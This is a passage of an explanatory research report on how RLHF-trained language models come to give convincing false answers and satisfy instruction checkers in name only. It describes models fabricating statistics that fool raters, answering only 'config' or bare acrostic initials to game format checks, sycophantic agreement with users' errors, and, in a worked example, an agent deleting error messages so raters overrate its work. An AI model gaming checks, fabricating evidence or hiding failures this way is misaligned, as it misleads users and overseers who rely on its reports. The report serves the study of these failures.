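# Convincing false answers and instruction-following conflicts in language models trained on human feedback

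## The training pipeline and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. Developers apply it after two earlier phases. The first, pretraining, is long and teaches the model to predict the next piece of a text. The second is shorter and trains it on examples of good answers. RLHF then pushes the model further towards the kind of answer people say they prefer. This report covers two characteristic problems in models trained with RLHF or closely related methods: convincing false answers and instruction-following conflicts.

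*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a convincing false answer. In a two-choice question about a passage on open-access journals, a model had to say whether redirecting funds would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. After RLHF, the model wrongly chose more money for publishers. It supported this choice with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures on what open access is worth to national economies. Wen and colleagues report that it had made up statistical evidence. Even if every figure were real, GDP and research budgets have little to do with publishers' income. The person checking the answer wrote "Agree!" and gave the statistics as a reason.

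The other failure concerns instructions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a list of definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with the string "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A model trained to satisfy such format rules returned only the four terms, each preceded by the string, without defining any of them.

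The usual explanation for both convincing false answers and instruction-following conflicts is that training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and the model learns to score well on that measure. This is an empirical claim, and there are other possible explanations, though people often repeat it as settled. A model might give false answers because it never learned the right ones, or because its pretraining text is full of confident errors. In either case, a better reward might not help much.

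### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and described what became the standard training pipeline. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

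Comparing two responses is quicker than writing an ideal one, so the next stage collects preferences. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts at this stage produced many more comparisons.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a single score for any response. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number, and it rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model:

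$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $r$ the score. Under the model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

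The formula takes into account which response won, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who South Africa's president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. They may have chosen it for the correct name, the greater length or the caveat, but the data point would be the same in each case. Now suppose that labellers, shown a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, choose the wrong one 73 times in 100. A reward model that fits these choices correctly will score the wrong answer about one point higher than the right one.

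In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It grows as the policy puts weight on responses the starting model seldom gave, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty expressly to limit overoptimisation, the point past which a higher score stops meaning a better response. They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to repair losses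 on public benchmarks.

This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first response's score minus the second's. With a one-point lead and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds increase about sevenfold. Any error in $r$ also enters the exponent. Two responses with equal scores keep their original odds.

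Three variants recur in the literature. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Best-of-N samples N responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by running tests on code or counting words.

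### Three rewards and the gaps between them

The preference formulas contain no term for truth. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The true reward is what developers want, which for a factual question is a correct answer. Human judgement is what one person concludes in the time available. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises.

Human judgements can be wrong because people miss mistakes when they are short of time or don't know the subject, and a fluent answer can make a mistake harder to notice. It also matters whose judgement is used. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user meant. Their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When two people disagree about which of two responses is better, no ranking can match both judgements, and agreement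 wouldn't prove that they were right.

The proxy reward differs from human judgement mostly for statistical reasons. The reward model learns from a limited sample and combines the preferences of people with different tastes into one scale. Its training responses also differ from those it scores during optimisation. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs of the SFT policies, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, including responses that were rare or absent in that sample. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model can predict unseen comparisons accurately and still be a poor optimisation target, because those comparisons come from the old distribution and the optimised policy produces a different one.

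The proxy can also miss the truth when no human gives the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, and it may be flawless at what it checks. The list of musical forms used the required markers, but the program didn't check the definitions because nobody had written code to do so.

Who is fooled depends on which gap the error is in. When the reward model makes a mistake that people would not, optimisation produces output that anyone would reject on sight, like the list without definitions. But if the reward model has learned a weakness of the raters themselves, such as a tendency to favour arguments that contain statistics, output that exploits the score can fool people too. The open-access example illustrates this second problem, which is hard to study because human approval, the usual measure of progress, would also rise.

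In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy reward misspecified if it ranks responses differently from the true objective. By that standard, practically every reward in use is misspecified. Reward hacking is a narrower problem that occurs when training raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

### Genuine conflicts and reward flaws

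When a model fails an instruction while serving some other goal, the two goals are sometimes in genuine conflict, meaning that no available response serves both. For example, if a user asks for something harmful, no response can both supply it and withhold it. Ouyang and colleagues met this problem and ranked the goals differently at different times. In training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A model can do badly on such an evaluation even if its reward faithfully reflects what the training labellers were asked to do.

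In a reward flaw, a response that serves both goals exists, but the reward does not favour it. One example is enough to show that such a response exists. For the musical forms, Yoon and colleagues print a response, from a model trained with a modified reward, that uses the markers and defines all four terms. An even clearer case is a request to explain a short Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before training on the format checker alone, the model wrote a sensible paragraph that obeyed the limit, and a language-model judge gave it 7 out of 10. After that training, it answered only "config", which scored 1 and complied with the limit no better than the paragraph had.

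*From Production Traffic to Post-Training (2026)* describes the same behavior in a company's in-house model. A system instruction required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the model, which had been trained with rewards from a checker, output only the required initials and left the user's question unanswered. It could have followed the instruction and answered the question by writing a seven-line answer with each line starting with the right letter.

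Even when a good response exists, it may be beyond the model's ability, which is why the paragraph from before training is such useful evidence in the "config" case. A constraint can also lower the quality of the best possible answer without ruling out a decent one, so that part of a measured decline comes from the constraint itself and the rest from the reward.

### What the explanation predicts

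If an imperfect reward causes these failures, it should already be higher for the bad behaviour before the model is trained on that reward. The test is to sample responses from the starting policy, score them, and compute the reward gap, which is the mean reward of responses with the unwanted feature minus the mean reward of responses without it. A positive gap fits the explanation. If the gap is zero or negative and the behaviour still becomes more common during training, that would count against it.

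A reward favours an error only if it scores the error higher than the alternative. Under the exact solution above, training doesn't change the relative odds of two responses with equal scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a roughly similar case in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Their reward models gave about the same score to responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to responses that didn't, and reinforcement learning left the tendency to follow such suggestions roughly unchanged. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, that training amplifies whatever error the reward overlooks.

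The gap also needs measuring over many responses. "Config" and the proper paragraph earned identical credit, so that pair alone shows no gap. But a paragraph will sometimes break a limit on repeated words, which a one-word answer cannot do. Over thousands of samples, that difference in pass rates would be enough to favour brevity.

Another check is timing: the behaviour should grow during the stage that optimises the reward in question. It would count against the explanation if the behaviour were already fully present after SFT or grew mainly at another stage. Outsiders can check this for some open models, whose developers publish a checkpoint from each stage. In three such series, Wang, Du and colleagues found that structured formatting became more common between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, then stayed flat through the final RLVR stage, which uses no reward model. Yoon and colleagues compared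 DPO and RLVR checkpoints to look for the loss of substance that format checkers might cause. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a new stage usually changes the prompts and data as well as the reward. A reward model may also have influenced the SFT checkpoint already, since Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT models by reward-model score.

The behaviour should also increase with stronger optimisation, meaning more training steps, a smaller $\beta$ or a larger N in best-of-N. A flat or falling curve would count against the explanation, unless the behaviour started near its ceiling. A rising curve would give only limited support, because longer training moves the policy further from its starting point whatever the reward is, so a general side effect of reinforcement learning would also increase.

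The most direct test is to change only the reward and keep the starting model, prompts, algorithm and amount of training the same. If the reward causes the behaviour, the behaviour should change too. Wen and colleagues ran one version of this test, training on true correctness in place of their proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues ran another with two reward models that each ranked 79.8% of unseen pairs correctly. Because the two were equally accurate, a difference in the resulting policies would have to come from what each one scores highly. The same number of steps can move a policy further under one reward than under another, so a fair comparison has to check how far each policy moved. If the bad behaviour appears just as strongly under a reward that does not favour it, the cause must lie in something the runs share, such as the pretrained model or the demonstrations it learned to imitate.

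## What human raters and reward models reward besides correctness

Raters can teach a reward model to prefer correct answers only if they can tell which answers are correct. Checking a date requires a search outside the task, but a rater can see at a glance how confident an answer sounds, how long it is and whether it agrees with the user. Raters who skip the search still have to choose an answer, and they have only these visible cues to judge by.

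Confident wording carries some information about whether an answer is correct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine language models, in most cases asking them to say how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt and 25% expected from guessing. So a rater who knows nothing about the subject does better by trusting the confident answer, even though 47% of confident answers are wrong. But during training, a model can learn to sound certain without getting any better at answering the questions.

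### Assertive tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first measures how much errors affect a response's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

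The crowdworkers also had trouble judging each kind of error separately. Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These were off topic, but there was no reason to expect more factual errors in them, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these responses. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then affects their answers to the separate questions.

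To isolate tone, they gave each model a hidden instruction to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers then marked errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
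|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive responses about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged errors in the assertive responses less than a third as often. The researchers' counts are rough because they cover about 60 responses per tone and come from people who knew the hypothesis. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers found more. Not every change of style has this effect. When the hidden instruction asked for simple or complex language instead, the number of factual errors crowdworkers flagged barely changed.

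Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), but the correlation alone doesn't show whether an assertive tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from those features:

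$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if response A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more, and $0$ if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature counts. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward written as a weighted sum of features a person can name. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

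A single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by up to about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong. The analysis is observational and depends on GPT-4's labels, so part of the apparent effect of agreement could come from another feature that tends to accompany it.

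In a further experiment, users stated 266 common misconceptions, and the researchers compared truthful responses that corrected each one with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing response, which was the best of 4,096 samples, while the bare correction gave no details. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

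Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery is unlikely to explain their errors, because they were judging arguments on a subject they didn't know and weren't the users who held the false belief. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object more generally that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. The figures here measure agreement with a stated belief, not whether anyone felt flattered.

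Rewarding agreement also doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two forms of sycophancy became less common, but some forms became more common during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Agreement is one of many things the reward model scores, so the outcome depends on how else the available responses differ.

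### Expressed certainty

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as much as on "I'm certain", so an answer doesn't need to claim certainty to be trusted, as long as it expresses no doubt.

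Checking a hedged answer is sensible, but rating it lower because of the hedge teaches the model to stop hedging. Zhou and colleagues also found that annotators of preference datasets used for training were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Reward models show a similar bias even for cues that raters never judged. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from a public test set and compared two copies of each, one with a high confidence score appended (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward model they tested, and a DPO model that can serve as one, consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. Reward-model training sets generally contain no such scores, so the models had presumably carried over a preference from something related, such as confident wording.

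Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model by training it further to prefer high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one, and used it for reinforcement learning. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. On a set of school mathematics problems, one of their policies had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control run with the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model stayed worse calibrated, which suggests that correcting the reward model improved calibration.

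### Which biases remain in recent reward models

These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since tried to remove the biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The preference for certainty persists in all five models. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and stated others directly. Hedging improves a wrong answer, but every model preferred the direct version. Hedging the correct answer reduced the rate at which the models picked it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

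Reward models also still favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. A model without this bias would never switch to the user's answer. Of the five models tested, the best switched on 24% of the questions and the oldest, a DeBERTa model, on 63%. The four newer models all did better than the DeBERTa model, but one of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, still switched on 58%.

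Length bias has reversed in several newer reward models. For school mathematics problems, the researchers paired a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer of about 170 words or a padded version of about 480. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer far more reliably when it was padded. The newer models picked it less reliably when it was padded, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A simple correlation between length and reward would have missed this, because one of the models that penalised padding still gave higher scores to longer responses across a general test set, where longer responses may well be better for other reasons.

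The audit also found two cues with no obvious connection to human taste. Scores differed by 2 to 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared in a list. They also correlated weakly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

The evidence on formatting is more indirect. Neither this audit nor the study by Hosking and colleagues varied headings, lists or bold type while keeping the content fixed. The checkpoint comparison by Wang, Du and colleagues is consistent with a reward for formatting, but it didn't isolate the effect of formatting either.

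Fein and colleagues reduced some reward model biases without retraining. For each bias, they found a direction in the model's internal activations, such as the one that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed the score. This reduced the biases for length, certainty and position, and lowered accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one point. It failed for agreement with the user, because it made the models follow fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones.

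Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against one of the audited reward models, with a penalty for each token. Responses got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The researchers attribute this to correlations between the features a reward model favours, which leave the policy other features to exploit when one is blocked.

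In the runs without a length penalty, the reward model scored direct answers above hedged ones, yet training on it didn't change the policy's confidence or accuracy. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't prove that the policy will acquire the corresponding behaviour, at least not in 600 steps from this starting model. Nor does an audit that finds no bias prove that a fix has worked. Lamparth and colleagues show mathematically that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved elsewhere. Checking a fix requires examining what a policy optimised on the new reward produces. They surveyed 30 published fixes and found none with enough evidence of this kind.

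### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the rater sees the whole response, but when a model runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only a log or a closing message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this situation formally.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that raters assign from what they can see. Sometimes they assign too much, and $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ is the average size of this overestimate, counting zero wherever there is none. $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ is the average underestimate. It follows that

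$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it looks better to raters (higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$) and they overestimate it more (higher $\bar{E}^+$). It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less (lower $\bar{E}^-$) but its true value $J$ is lower. Both definitions concern averages, and neither requires an intention to deceive.

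For example, suppose that an agent installs software. A success is worth 10 points to the user and a failure 0. The rater sees only the log. An error message tells the rater that the installation failed. If the log is silent, the rater thinks it 80% likely that everything worked and gives 8 points. Compare three policies:

- **Plain reporting:** The agent prints any errors and otherwise nothing. It succeeds half the time.
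- **Deleting errors:** The agent suppresses all error messages. It succeeds only 40% of the time, because it can't use the messages to correct its mistakes.
- **Long proof:** The agent prints errors and succeeds half the time. After each success it adds a long demonstration that everything works, which convinces the rater completely but costs the user a point's worth of reading time.

| Policy | True value $J$ | $\bar{E}^+$ | $\bar{E}^-$ | Raters' score $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ |
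|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reporting | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Deleting errors | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Long proof | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Plain reporting is best for the user but gets the lowest score. Compared with it, deleting errors is deceptive inflation and the long proof is overjustification. Plain reporting would never score highest, even with more suspicious raters, because they can't tell its successes from hidden failures. If they thought a silent log was only 50% likely to mean success, deleting errors would score 5 and plain reporting 2.5. Below 45%, the long proof would score highest.

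The paper proves that this is a general pattern. Its proof compares a policy that gets the best scores from raters but is not truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that raters score lower. The first has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the second, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. This means its $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, its $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, or both. A higher $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

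### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Having more people judge each pair and discarding the labels they disagree on removes independent mistakes, such as misclicks or lapses of attention, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove biases that the raters share.

Suppose a confident wrong answer has a 60% chance of persuading each rater. A majority vote of five raters is then wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 raters is wrong about 98% of the time. Agreement checks don't solve this, because two such raters agree on 52% of pairs and 69% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Adding raters makes the majority vote more accurate on questions where most raters are right, so it helps most where the data was already fairly good.

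Sharma and colleagues collected five judgements for each pair of responses, but the majority choice was still less reliable on harder misconceptions. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But raters also agree when they all overlook the same error. Majority voting can also discard the best judgement if one rater in four looks the fact up and the other three don't.

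Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another possible source of shared bias. Annotators who work under stress or read distressing material for hours might come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state shifts their preference by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$ however many raters there are. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which a reward model would fit with a reward difference of about 0.12.

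The paper proposes an audit framework but reports no measurements. The values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, and the pilot study is still a plan. Even if the pilot succeeds, it will only show whether the proposed measures can detect differences in emotional style between training stages of an open model. It won't show that the raters' state caused those differences. The paper acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking.

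*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that no amount of preference data can remove the reward for agreement, because "which is better?" mixes too many considerations into one choice. It recommends asking what is wrong with a response instead, because anyone can verify a factual error independently of context. Hosking and colleagues provide some support for this, as raters they asked to look for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But when they asked crowdworkers directly whether responses contained factual errors, the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors in assertive responses. Asking about errors may help, but someone also has to check for them, and the study paid crowdworkers 60 pence to examine a pair of responses.

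## How optimisation enlarges an error in the reward

If a reward model scores a confident falsehood slightly higher than the honest answer, training makes the language model tell the falsehood more often. The size of the increase depends on how often the starting model already told it and how strongly training optimises the score. For the standard RLHF objective, a short derivation gives the exact increase.

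### Reweighting the starting model's answers

From here on, $\beta$ stands for the strength of optimisation. It is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient that had the same letter earlier, so a larger $\beta$ now means a weaker penalty. For a single prompt, with $\pi_0$ as the starting model, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;=\;-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}\right]$$

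The right-hand side puts both terms under one average. Its denominator, $\pi_0 e^{\beta r}$, is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[e^{\beta r(y)}]$, turns it into a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is the exact solution stated earlier:

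$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

In other words, the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

Say the starting model tells a confident falsehood 10% of the time and gives an honest reply otherwise, and the falsehood scores one point higher. At $\beta=1$ the falsehood has a weight of $0.1\times e\approx0.27$ against 0.9 for the honest reply, so its share rises to about 23%. At $\beta=3$ its weight is about 2.0 and its share about 69%. The same one-point lead has very different effects from other starting points:

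| Starting share of the falsehood | Share at $\beta=1$ | Share at $\beta=3$ | $\beta$ needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 0 |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 6.9 |

Only the product of $\beta$ and the lead matters, so strong optimisation can turn a small bias into a large effect. A lead of 0.24 points, the most that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, raises the probability of a response from 10% to 12% at $\beta=1$ and to 55% at $\beta=10$. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and a run that stops early falls short of it.

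In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes RLHF with the same exponential weighting and concludes that RLHF raises welfare when the reward follows true quality but can amplify the reward's error when it doesn't.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to work out when a behaviour becomes more common. Let $g(y)$ be any bounded measure of a response. For sycophancy, it is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their main theorem is

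$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when responses from the starting model that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$. So the starting model and the reward together determine the direction of the change, and researchers can estimate it before training.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

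$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the behaviour's starting share, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that show it, and $m_0$ is the average over responses that don't. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is evenly split, 0.09 at a share of 10% and about 0.001 at a share of 0.1%. This is why a model that almost never gives the bad response barely shifts. As Shapira and colleagues put it, a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, has almost nothing for the reward to amplify.

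That protection has a limit. With a one-point lead and $\beta=10$, even a response that started at a probability of 0.1% would end up at 96%. A real run might still never reach that figure, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, and the policy may produce a very rare one too seldom.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately

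$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\times(\text{reward gap})$$

For the falsehood that started at 10%, the predicted rise at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.90 percentage points, and the exact rise is 0.94. Across many prompts, the gaps matter most where the model is about equally likely to give either answer, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there. A gap near zero should produce little change, which fits the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues in which sycophancy did not grow.

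The objective has no term for effort, so an answer being easier to produce matters only if that leads to higher average scores. A popular account of reward hacking is harder to reconcile with this. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that when a flawed reward gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, training pushes the model towards the fabrication because it takes less effort to produce.

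Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N changes the average of $g$ by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the scores rank the responses, not on the distances between them. If the falsehood always outscores the honest reply, even by only a hundredth of a point, best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the $N$ samples. When each sample has a 10% chance of containing the falsehood, that happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with 16.

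### Rare responses with very high scores

A favourable reward gap doesn't guarantee a good result when optimisation is strong. As $\beta$ grows, a few of the highest-scoring responses can outweigh all the others in the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$.

Suppose every honest reply scores 1. Most falsehoods score 0, but one in 20 is so persuasive that it scores 4. The average falsehood then scores 0.2, so the reward gap is −0.8 and the reward model appears to punish lying. Starting from a 10% share of falsehoods, the optimum is:

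| $\beta$ | Share of falsehoods |
|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 69% |

Mild optimisation reduces falsehoods, but stronger optimisation fills the output with persuasive ones. This also happens with best-of-N, where four samples cut the share of falsehoods to 2% and 200 samples raise it to 63%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can happen too. When a few correcting responses have very high scores, agreement first rises with $\beta$ and then falls. In both cases, checking average scores or doing a short trial run would lead to the wrong prediction about stronger optimisation.

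### From a rater's preference to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. They take all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. In the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two responses. The average therefore equals the reward gap if raters' choices fit the model exactly and the data is unlimited.

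The reward gap is an average of log-odds, so the overall win rate can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the tenth is so absurd that it has only a 1.5% chance. Raters then prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the reward gap is slightly negative, at about −0.05, because the absurd response's very low log-odds outweigh the slightly positive log-odds of the other nine.

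Raters' choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so the paper also proves a version that allows for error. If all the probabilities on these mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the reward gap is at least the raters' average log-odds minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the subtracted term is 0.22, so the gap is guaranteed to be positive if raters consistently prefer agreement more than about 56% of the time.

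The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that this bias should be strongest in systems where users rate the answers to their own questions. If people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it, these systems should learn a larger reward for agreement than systems with independent raters.

### The test on sycophancy

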